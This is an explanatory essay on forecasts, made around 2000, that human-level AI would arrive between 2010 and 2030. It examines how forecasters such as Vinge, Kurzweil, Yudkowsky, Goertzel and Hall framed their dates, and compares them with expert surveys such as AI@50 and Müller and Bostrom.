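# Forecasts of human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, and why they favoured the later years

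## What does a forecast of "2010 to 2030, probably late" claim?

Around 2000, a number of computer scientists, roboticists and futurists expected machines to match the human intellect within a few decades. Their combined forecast was roughly that human-level AI would arrive between about 2010 and 2030, more likely late in that period than early, and by about 2040 at the latest. No single known text contains all of that. The forecasters argued from different premises and were often predicting different events.

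The forecasters came from a few small circles. Some built robots, most notably Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who had compared computers with brains since the 1970s. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote as members of the transhumanist movement, which advocates using technology to go beyond human biological limits. A few, such as Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, ran small projects to build a generally intelligent machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote for a much larger public. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced 18 of the 65 individual predictions in one collection to a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or corresponded with people who did. Because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence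 than agreement among strangers would be. Muehlhauser also warned that the people who assembled the collection had ties to the same network, and that a search among machine-learning researchers might have turned up quite different dates.

In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, though he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built by the end of the century.

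### What the date refers to

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. AI Impacts (2014), a group that collects evidence about AI timelines, sets out several choices that "roughly" leaves open. One choice is whether price matters. A machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense, but no employer would use it, and an affordable one might not arrive until an unknown number of years later. Another choice is which skills count, which could be all the economically valuable ones or a narrower set such as the ability to do AI research. The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI of 2016 and 2022 used a strict test, that unaided machines "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts them. Someone using that test should give a later date than someone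 who only wants a machine competent at most office work.

Human performance is also an imprecise standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that *performs at the level of a human* has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and available tools, and it rejects the phrase as a basis for theory. The problem is milder for a forecast, which still has meaning if the standard rises from an average adult to the best expert in each field, though its date moves later.

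AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is the later and now usual name for about the same thing. Forecasters around 2000 mostly didn't use it. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*, traces the term to a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, which was soon forgotten. The term caught on only after 2002. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the phrase.

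People who use the term AGI still disagree about what it means. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the kinds of problems that psychologists set to people. Other definitions use only economic results. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by a group that evaluates AI models, cites one that requires world output to grow by ten per cent. Whether AGI has arrived can depend on the definition chosen. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that it had. His host had just defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a test that, as Kahn notes, few AI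 researchers accept.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess program fails that test, and so does a company or the scientific community, since neither is an intellect and both are worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. Most of these writers expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be short. One reason, which Bostrom (2000) gives in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, is that if computers double in speed every two years, a human-level program will run 128 times faster after fourteen years, even if nobody improves the program. Another is that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill will be far better at many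 of them, so AI Impacts expects the first "human-level" system to be superhuman in practice.

The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thinks it follows almost at once from the first greater-than-human mind, whether a computer, a network or an enhanced person. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the word more broadly, for a period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life and people merge with their machines.

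Because these definitions differ, a tally that lists Kurzweil, Vinge and Bostrom under "AI around 2030" combines forecasts of different events. Kurzweil has long named 2029 for a machine that passes a valid Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text cannot tell the machine from a person. He treats that as human-level intelligence, and he dates the Singularity to 2045. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him giving both dates. On his schedule, human-level AI exists in 2030 and the Singularity is fifteen years away. Vinge would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence had not appeared by 2030, which puts the Singularity itself at about that year or before. In a 2008 note, Bostrom gave superintelligence less than an even chance by 2033, but someone could hold that view and think human-level AI quite likely by the same year.

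Kurzweil's fifteen-year gap is also harder to justify than it looks. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expects the computers built in one year in the early 2030s to match the processing capacity of all living human brains, and those built in one year in the mid-2040s to have a billion times that capacity. He counts only the second milestone as the Singularity. AI Impacts reasonably finds it unclear why the first would not be disruptive enough to count.

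The arrival of brain-equivalent hardware is also often treated as the arrival of AI. Such hardware is a computer that can perform as many operations per second as the brain is estimated to perform. Early estimates are in operations per second (ops) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Bostrom's 1998 paper estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 ops, which is 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. A forecast date for brain-equivalent hardware is a date for the raw computing power only, and someone still has to write the software.

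### The forms a forecast can take

A single year is the most quotable form of forecast but the least informative. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation gave 2021 for the Singularity, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, but with no margin of error, it is unclear whether arrival in 2035 would have made the forecast nearly right or simply wrong. Good's 1959 forecast was more informative because it included a margin. He guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. A margin of this kind is wider on the late side (ten years) than on the early side (under seven), which suits projects that overrun more often than they finish early.

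A range of years can express what a forecaster believes or show how a result changes with the assumptions. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This states a belief but gives no probability, since a person may be surprised by something he gave one chance in five, or only by something he gave one in fifty. Bostrom's paper gives ranges of 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024 for when supercomputers would reach his low and high estimates of the brain's computing power. These ranges also carry no probability. The earlier year in each assumes that computing power doubles every 12 months, and the later year assumes that it doubles every 18.

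The median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Richard Sutton, a machine learning researcher, put it at 2040 in a 2015 talk. A median doesn't show how much later the event might happen if it hasn't happened by then. Legg gave 2028 "in expectation" in 2009. An expected date is the average of all possible years, each weighted by its probability. A small chance of a very late arrival makes the average years later but barely changes the median. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the average has no finite value.

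Survey respondents often give several dates, each for a different probability. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki table of forecasts, records a 2011 conference poll in which the answers ran from about 2015 to 2030 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, from 2040 to 2080 for 50%, and from 2100 to 2250 for 90%. The 10% dates overlap with the forecasts made in 2000, but the 90% dates are at least sixty years after 2040.

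The fullest form of forecast assigns a probability to every year or decade, with a remainder for "later or never". In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until a clear sign that human-level AI is near. The probability in this distribution declines slowly and never reaches zero, so it sets no year by which the event must have happened. Their median was about sixty years away, roughly as long as the field had already existed.

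A forecast of any form may be conditional. Moravec wrote in 1978 that cheap hardware equal to a brain was ten years off and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom offered "the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Ten years later he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and could also have outlined a case against. People who list his paper as a prediction for 2033 omit that qualification.

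### An invented forecast

As an invented example, suppose that in 2000 a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in the 2010s, a 60% chance in the 2020s, a 20% chance in the 2030s, and no chance after that.

The forecast's window, the span of years in which the forecaster expects the event, is 2010 to 2030, and it holds 80% of the probability. The forecast is later-weighted, meaning that the later years of the window get more probability than the earlier ones, here three times as much. Its latest date, the year by which the forecaster is sure or nearly sure that the event will have happened, is 2040. If the probability is spread evenly within each decade, the median date is the end of 2024.

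These claims are separate. Each of the other rows below, also invented, has different numbers, so that the forecast makes only two of the three claims.

| Invented forecast | 2010s | 2020s | 2030s | 2040 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| No late weighting | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| No latest date | 20% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| A different window | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |

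The forecaster in the third row agrees with the first up to 2030 but still sees a fair chance that there will be no human-level AI in 2040. The forecaster in the last row also thinks human-level AI is three times as likely to arrive in the 2020s as in the 2010s, but puts most of the probability outside 2010 to 2030.

A further quantity, the hazard rate, shows what kind of reason each claim needs. It is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

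hazard rate in a year = probability of that year ÷ probability of that year and everything after it

The same division works for decades. In the example, the hazard for the 2010s is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. For the 2020s it is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, because only 80 points remain when that decade begins. For the 2030s it is 20 ÷ 20, or 100%. The 2030s get the same probability as the 2010s, but a forecaster who reaches 2030 without human-level AI must be certain that it will arrive within ten years.

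By comparison, a constant hazard of 10% a year from 2010 onwards gives about 65% to the 2010s, 23% to the 2020s, 8% to the 2030s and 4% to 2040 and beyond. A constant hazard always favours the earliest years, because the event can first happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened already. It also always leaves some probability after any given date. Anyone who puts more weight on the 2020s than on the 2010s is therefore claiming that the hazard rises, and needs to explain why.

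Supporting the window requires a different argument, about when the necessary ingredients will come together, and it usually relies on dates for brain-equivalent hardware. A latest date is the hardest of the three to support, because it requires ruling out every way the work could stall or fail. Vinge himself described one. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the machines of the early 1990s might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come. He kept his window but did not claim a latest date.

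## Who expected human-level AI in those years, and in what words?

### Vinge: 2005 to 2030

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years. Because a forecast can't be proved wrong if its date is always thirty years away, Vinge added fixed years in brackets: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The later limit is seven years after 2023, when his thirty years would end.

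The event in that sentence is broader than AI, since Vinge also counted networks and enhanced people. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than pure AI. Someone could therefore accept his range and still expect human-level AI after 2030.

Vinge also thought the software would probably take many false starts to write, so self-aware machines would not arrive until computers were substantially more powerful than brains. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to a brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Anyone who held both views should have expected thinking machines towards the end of Vinge's range or after it. Vinge did not draw that conclusion, and he did not treat any part of his range as more likely than another.

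He kept to the range for at least seventeen years. In 2003 he annotated the essay for a reprint, which appears as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), and wrote that the years still seemed reasonable, even though he added what he had come to consider the strongest argument against the Singularity. He argued that people might build computers with enough raw power but never manage to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law for such a world, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Every thousandfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software, so a steady hardware trend would be a poor guide to the date.

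Vinge kept to the same schedule in his notes for a July 2010 conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), when five of the 25 years had passed. He called the event the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future". The word "non-catastrophic" makes the forecast conditional, since a nuclear war that stopped the work would not count against it.

### Kurzweil: 2029

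In early 2008, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 people would have "both the hardware and the software to achieve human level artificial intelligence", including emotional intelligence. Boyers, in *Artificial Intelligence at Human Level by 2029?*, relayed the prediction to readers of the technology site Slashdot. Kurzweil's *merging of mind and machine* (2008), written for a Scientific American special report on robots, predicts that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020, but that the software would take until 2029. It also predicts, more loosely, machines with the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills "within a quarter of a century", or by 2033, counting from 2008.

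Kurzweil had made the general argument earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and he used this to convert other people's estimates into earlier ones. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that a century of progress at that rate would take only 25 calendar years. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, it would take about thirty. He argued that people who extrapolate in a straight line expect too much in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and too little in the long term, because they ignore exponential growth.

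The essay also predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware with the capability of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, according to *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way. By 2008 Kurzweil had moved the date for one brain up to about 2020, but he still expected human-level AI in 2029, the year his 2005 book gives for a machine passing the Turing test. In January 2013 an interviewer asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and he answered, "On that question I've consistently said 2029" (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*).

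None of these statements includes a probability or a margin of error. AI Impacts describes the 2029 date in the book as based mostly on hardware extrapolation, but by Kurzweil's own figures the hardware would be ready six to nine years earlier. The remaining years are an allowance for software, so the date also depends on the size of that allowance.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: 2005 to 2020

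Yudkowsky expected the Singularity sooner than Vinge or Kurzweil did. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that intended to build a self-improving AI. The institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

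Yudkowsky (2001) also stated much the same belief as a probability in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, a post to the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists. He described his estimate as "a curve peaking at 2008-2010" that fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020. He assumed that world events would continue more or less as usual, without a nuclear war, and that the Singularity Institute would exist.

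The 5% could refer to all the years after 2020 together or to each single year. If less than 5% of the total probability lay after 2020, he was nearly sure that the event would have happened by then. If the curve showed the chance for each single year, the years after 2020 could together hold well over 5%. For example, a curve that stood at 4% in 2020 and fell by a quarter each year would leave 12% for the years after 2020. On both readings, the most likely years are in the first half of his range, so the forecast is weighted towards the early years.

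In January 2001 another subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky had moved his date from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and wondered what the new date was based on. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky's main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously pictured the whole human race pooling its computing power for the job.

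He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain needs an enormous number of them working in parallel to do jobs that a fast chip can do one step at a time. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that cut alone brings the date forward by fifteen to twenty years, about the gap between 2025 and 2008.

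He had two other, weaker reasons. The first was that nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science and commercial AI had advanced much faster than he expected. The second was that he had begun to ask how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the Singularity. That is a good reason to plan for an early date, but it isn't evidence that the date will be early. He made this distinction himself in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from about the same time, where he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he feared that more destructive technologies would otherwise arrive first, but noted that this was "not the most likely date".

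In July 2001 Yudkowsky came close to naming a latest date for the Singularity. He had told the list that anyone under forty had what amounted to a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, and a subscriber objected that this sounded like faith. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, answered that he could give no real probability to a Singularity as late as 2030 because it was "simply too far out". He thought an unforeseen setback would delay it only until 2020, and that the coming technologies would either kill everyone or save everyone before 2030. The subscriber had also asked for numerical arguments, but Yudkowsky declined to give any, arguing that a calculation with enough slack in it can prove anything. That is a fair complaint about extrapolation, but it meant that he based the guarantee on his intuition about the technologies.

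In *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), posted that January, Yudkowsky gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until an arrival outside the range seemed unlikely. The subscriber he was answering thought he had said "between 2008 and 2025" a year earlier. The subscriber may have misread the exchange with Fehlinger, in which Yudkowsky mentioned 2025 only to call it ridiculously late.

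Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work, asking readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of "a different person" who happened to have the same name. The forecast of January 2002 falls just after that cut-off. Although the notice is good evidence of what he came to believe, the posts are still evidence of what people on these lists expected in 2001.

### Voss, Goertzel and Hall: forecasts that depend on money and ideas

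Voss said in 2007 that general AI would take less than ten years, or before 2017. In *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, which is undated and on his website, Goertzel's best guess for human-level AGI without a massive infusion of money is "sometime between 2020 and 2035". With such an infusion, intelligently managed, he thinks it could take three to five years. The FAQ mentions OpenCog, the open-source project Goertzel launched in 2008, so it dates from that year or later.

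He thought a few million dollars would pay for a prototype, an early-stage AGI with roughly the abilities of a toddler, in a robot body. Hundreds of millions would pay for something like a Manhattan Project, which could reach the level of a human adult in the same three to five years if its managers ran it very effectively. This short forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it can be tested only if somebody spends the money, and even then a defender can blame the management. The range of 2020 to 2035 is the more useful forecast, and it excludes the 2010s. He found Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity plausible but allowed anything from 2020 to about 2100.

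J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, tied his dates to two ways of building a mind. Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, compared Kurzweil's estimate that a human-equivalent machine needs 10,000 teraops (a teraop is a trillion operations per second) with estimates, such as Moravec's, that were a hundred to a thousand times lower. He thought the figures were consistent because the low ones assume that programmers will find efficient algorithms for what the brain does, while the high one assumes that they must simulate the brain in more detail.

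Hall then asked when $1,000 would buy each amount. By his figures, it would buy 1 teraop in 2010 and 1,000 in 2020, which implies 10 teraops in about 2013 and 10,000 in about 2023. He concluded that AI with sophisticated algorithms would become viable in the 2010s and brute-force AI in the 2020s. But he argued that a company would pay at least a million dollars for a good decision-maker. In 2006 that sum already bought enough computing power for AI with sophisticated algorithms, and he wrote that "we only need to know how to program it."

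Hall could not say when that missing knowledge would come. He thought the key step would be a program that learns and extends itself, and said only that the breakthrough could come within ten years and that it would be foolish to rule this out. Elsewhere he expected machines to take about a decade, probably the 2020s, to pass through the range of human ability. This is one of the few forecasts to treat human-level AI as a period, in which machines match the least able people some years before they match the most able.

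### Other dates from the lists and websites

Opinions on the mailing lists varied much more than these names suggest. In the October 2001 thread in which Yudkowsky described his curve, Dan Clemmensen proposed that members sort themselves by the date they expected. He wrote that he was "still on track for 2006" and put most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, with the newer ones nearer 2015 to 2020. Another member, Spike Jones, expected about fifty more years, or around 2051.

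Three months later Clemmensen admitted that his date was arbitrary. In 1996 he had predicted the Singularity within ten years, and he had kept to that. Robert Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, thought 2016 was a better date than 2006. He thought a supercomputer of human capacity might exist before 2006, but it would fill a room, and better software might make it only ten to a hundred times faster. To improve further, an AI would need new hardware, which people would have to supply until it could make its own. Bradbury expected small groups to have computing power equal to a human mind between 2010 and 2015, and thought the chance of a self-evolving AI would then go up "significantly". He was describing a rising hazard rate, but gave no numbers for it.

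Some dates discussed on the lists came from outsiders. Finney (2002), in *Re: New Scientist Note*, quoted Ian Pearson, the resident futurist at British Telecom, who expected computers to "catch up in overall intelligence with humans" by 2015. The thread began with Pearson's claim in *New Scientist* of a design 50,000 million times smarter than the brain, with a target date of 2010. Finney suspected a transcription error.

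Vinge's years also appeared in other people's books. *Excerpts from The Spike*, taken from the science writer Damien Broderick's 2001 book, gives 2005 to 2030 as the period for machines that match people, provided that hardware only a hundred or a thousand times better than what existed would be enough. The range comes from a passage about one of Vinge's lectures, so it is not a separate forecast.

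*Singularity FAQ for Dummies* (Bats, 2005), published on a transhumanist website, makes one of the clearest cases for the 2020s. Jan-Willem Bats expected a $1,000 processor to match the brain by 2020, and researchers to finish reverse-engineering the brain in 2030. He concluded that builders would probably have the software "well before 2030", because they would not need to understand all of the brain first. He treated hardware and software as separate requirements, so the later of the two sets the date, which falls in the 2020s unless both come early. He thought the hardware would probably come early. He wrote that extrapolations had moved its date from 2035 to 2030 and then to 2020, and he expected the date to keep moving closer.

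On the Extropians list, Eugene Leitl joked that a forecaster who says 2040 or 2050 can easily avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or a dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies. In a second post under *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), Yudkowsky agreed that some people cannot bear the thought of looking foolish.

### Ranges, probabilities and late years

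The table lists the main forecasts in order of writing.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Years named | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005 to 2030 | Would be surprised by an earlier or later date |
| Yudkowsky, July 2001 | Singularity or catastrophe | Before 2030 | "Cast-iron guarantee" |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, peak at 2008 to 2010 | Below 5% at 2005 and 2020 |
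| Bradbury, 2002 | Singularity | 2016 | None |
| Pearson, quoted by Finney, 2002 | Computers equal to people in overall intelligence | 2015 | None |
| Bats, 2005 | AI superior to people | Hardware by 2020, software well before 2030 | "Probably" |
| Hall, 2006 | AI of human capacity | 2010s with good algorithms, 2020s by brute force | Foolish to rule out the next ten years |
| Voss, 2007 | General AI | Before 2017 | None |
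| Kurzweil, quoted by Boyers, 2008 | Human-level AI | 2029 | None |
| Goertzel, *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, 2008 or later | Human-level AGI | 2020 to 2035, or 3 to 5 years with massive funding | "Best guess" |

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Goertzel gave ranges, and Hall gave decades. Only Yudkowsky put a number on his confidence.

Kurzweil, Bats and Goertzel favoured the late years only in the sense that they named dates in the 2020s or after and none in the 2010s. Hall leaned the same way but left the 2010s open. Yudkowsky, Voss, Pearson and Bradbury favoured the early years. No one in the table considered the whole window from 2010 to 2030 and argued that its second half was likelier. The late weighting therefore appears only when someone pools the forecasts, and it depends on whom they include. A pool of Vinge, Kurzweil, Hall and Goertzel leans late, but one made up of the people who posted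 most confidently on the Extropians list in 2001 would lean towards 2010.

No known post on the Extropians or SL4 lists, and no known transhumanist web page from 2000 to 2006, combines a window of 2010 to 2030, greater weight on the later years and a limit of 2040. Clemmensen's "mainstream" projections ran to 2050. Of these forecasters, only Yudkowsky named a year, 2030, by which he was practically certain human-level AI would arrive.

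## Did other experts of the time agree?

Vinge, Kurzweil and the others chose to publish a date, and people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to do that than people who don't. Surveys also reach people who never volunteered a forecast. About a dozen surveys between 1972 and 2013 included a question about when human-level AI would arrive. AI researchers in general and technologists mostly gave dates well after 2030, and some answered "never". People trying to build AGI gave earlier dates, but even they typically thought the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% only by about 2035 to 2040. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists no survey between 1972 and 2005, so nobody knows what a cross-section of AI researchers would have answered in 2000.

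### AI researchers and technologists

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. One respondent chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

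The answer options were coarse, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that someone who expected thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, only 18 of the 62 respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, the period Simon had named in 1960, so the field as a whole was less optimistic than its most quoted members.

In 2005 William Bainbridge published the answers of 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science). They named the year when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median was 2085. This is one of the latest medians in any survey, even though the question required only that people be able to build the machine, which should have produced earlier dates. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge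 Survey*, few of the respondents worked in AI.

The participants in AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, knew the field much better. They included many prominent AI researchers, all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and graduate students. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, nine (7%) said within 25 years, or by 2031. Another 14 said 26 to 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never.

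The phrase "every other aspect" may have made people less optimistic, since it could include emotion or consciousness. A second question asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and it drew more optimistic answers. Of 89 respondents, 25 (28%) said that we would within 25 years or that we already did. Many of them evidently thought that building a complete machine would take much longer than gaining the understanding needed to start on one.

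The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, rather than asking them for dates. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take two centuries. Six of the experts also commented on whether progress was speeding up, and only one thought so. Hanson's method has the advantage that experts know their field's past better than its future, but it is hard to estimate what fraction of the work is done without knowing how much there is in total.

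### People working on AGI

In 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked for Goertzel's company Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers, with a median between 2030 and 2050. This was by far the largest survey of the period, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, describe Klein's respondents as mostly AI optimists.

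Goertzel helped to run a more careful survey at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 participants, 17 of whom were doing AI research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 50% date was 2030 for an AI that could do as well as a third-grade child (about nine years old) and 2045 for one that could do science worthy of a Nobel prize. According to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a Slashdot post by destinyland, seven of the 21 expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years.

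People usually quote the Turing test date, but it may not refer to human-level AI. When some respondents asked which version of the test to consider, the survey team told them to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. AI Impacts infers in *AGI-09 Survey* that the team meant ordinary social conversation, which is less demanding than the full range of intellectual work.

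The team also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. (Because of a typing error, some respondents read $1 billion.) The dates moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought that so much money would slow research by turning researchers into administrators. One noted that new tools have to be built from earlier ones, which takes time at any budget. Others recalled expensive projects that had relied on a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. The result also counts against Goertzel's own view that massive, well-managed funding could bring AGI in three to five years.

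Two other polls gave the window more support. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat questioned 60 people at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel asked 37 people a similar question. About half of them worked on AGI. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. However, Kruel asked only about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and a machine could match people in those fields before it matched them at everything else.

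### The Oxford surveys

In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence held by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The 35 respondents gave median dates of 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress.

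The spread of the answers is stronger evidence against the early forecasts than the medians are. No respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, and only about a quarter gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Nobody gave it a 90% chance before 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this was an informal poll of a small, self-selected group, but people who attend a conference on machine intelligence are more likely to lean towards early dates than late ones.

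Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of the expert surveys in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. These figures leave out anyone who answered "never", which 28 people did for the 90% date, so the true median for 90% is later than 2075. The average 50% date was 2081, because a few people named years many centuries away.

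### How the choice of respondents moves the date

All four groups answered the same question within about six months of each other, so differences between them must come mainly from who was in each. The 72 respondents from two AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for the world's 100 most cited AI authors. The overall date was also 2040, in good part because AGI conference-goers made up 42% of the replies. Their share was that high partly because 65% of those invited answered, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association.

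Individual published forecasts show the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by sixty or more among the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as AGI researchers. AGI researchers' dates may be too early, because people who think a goal is close are more likely to choose it as their life's work, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had also thought hardest about the problem, so their dates deserve some weight.

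Sceptics may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics were missing from their results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Only three replied, too few to settle the matter. Two of the three were among the most cited authors, and they gave earlier dates than that group had.

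The surveys that asked for probabilities gave surprisingly similar results, but this is weak evidence that the results are right. Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, thinks the similarity mostly shows that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions.

### How much of expert opinion lay inside the window?

The last two columns of the table give rough estimates for the surveys that asked for dates at several probabilities. They assume that the probability rises in a straight line between the median dates. For example, the most cited authors gave 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050, which works out to about 19% by 2030.

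| Respondents | 10% date | 50% date | Chance by 2030 | Chance after 2040, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 30% | 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 14% | 68% |
| Kruel's respondents | 2025 | 2035 | 30% | 44% |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 28% | 50% |
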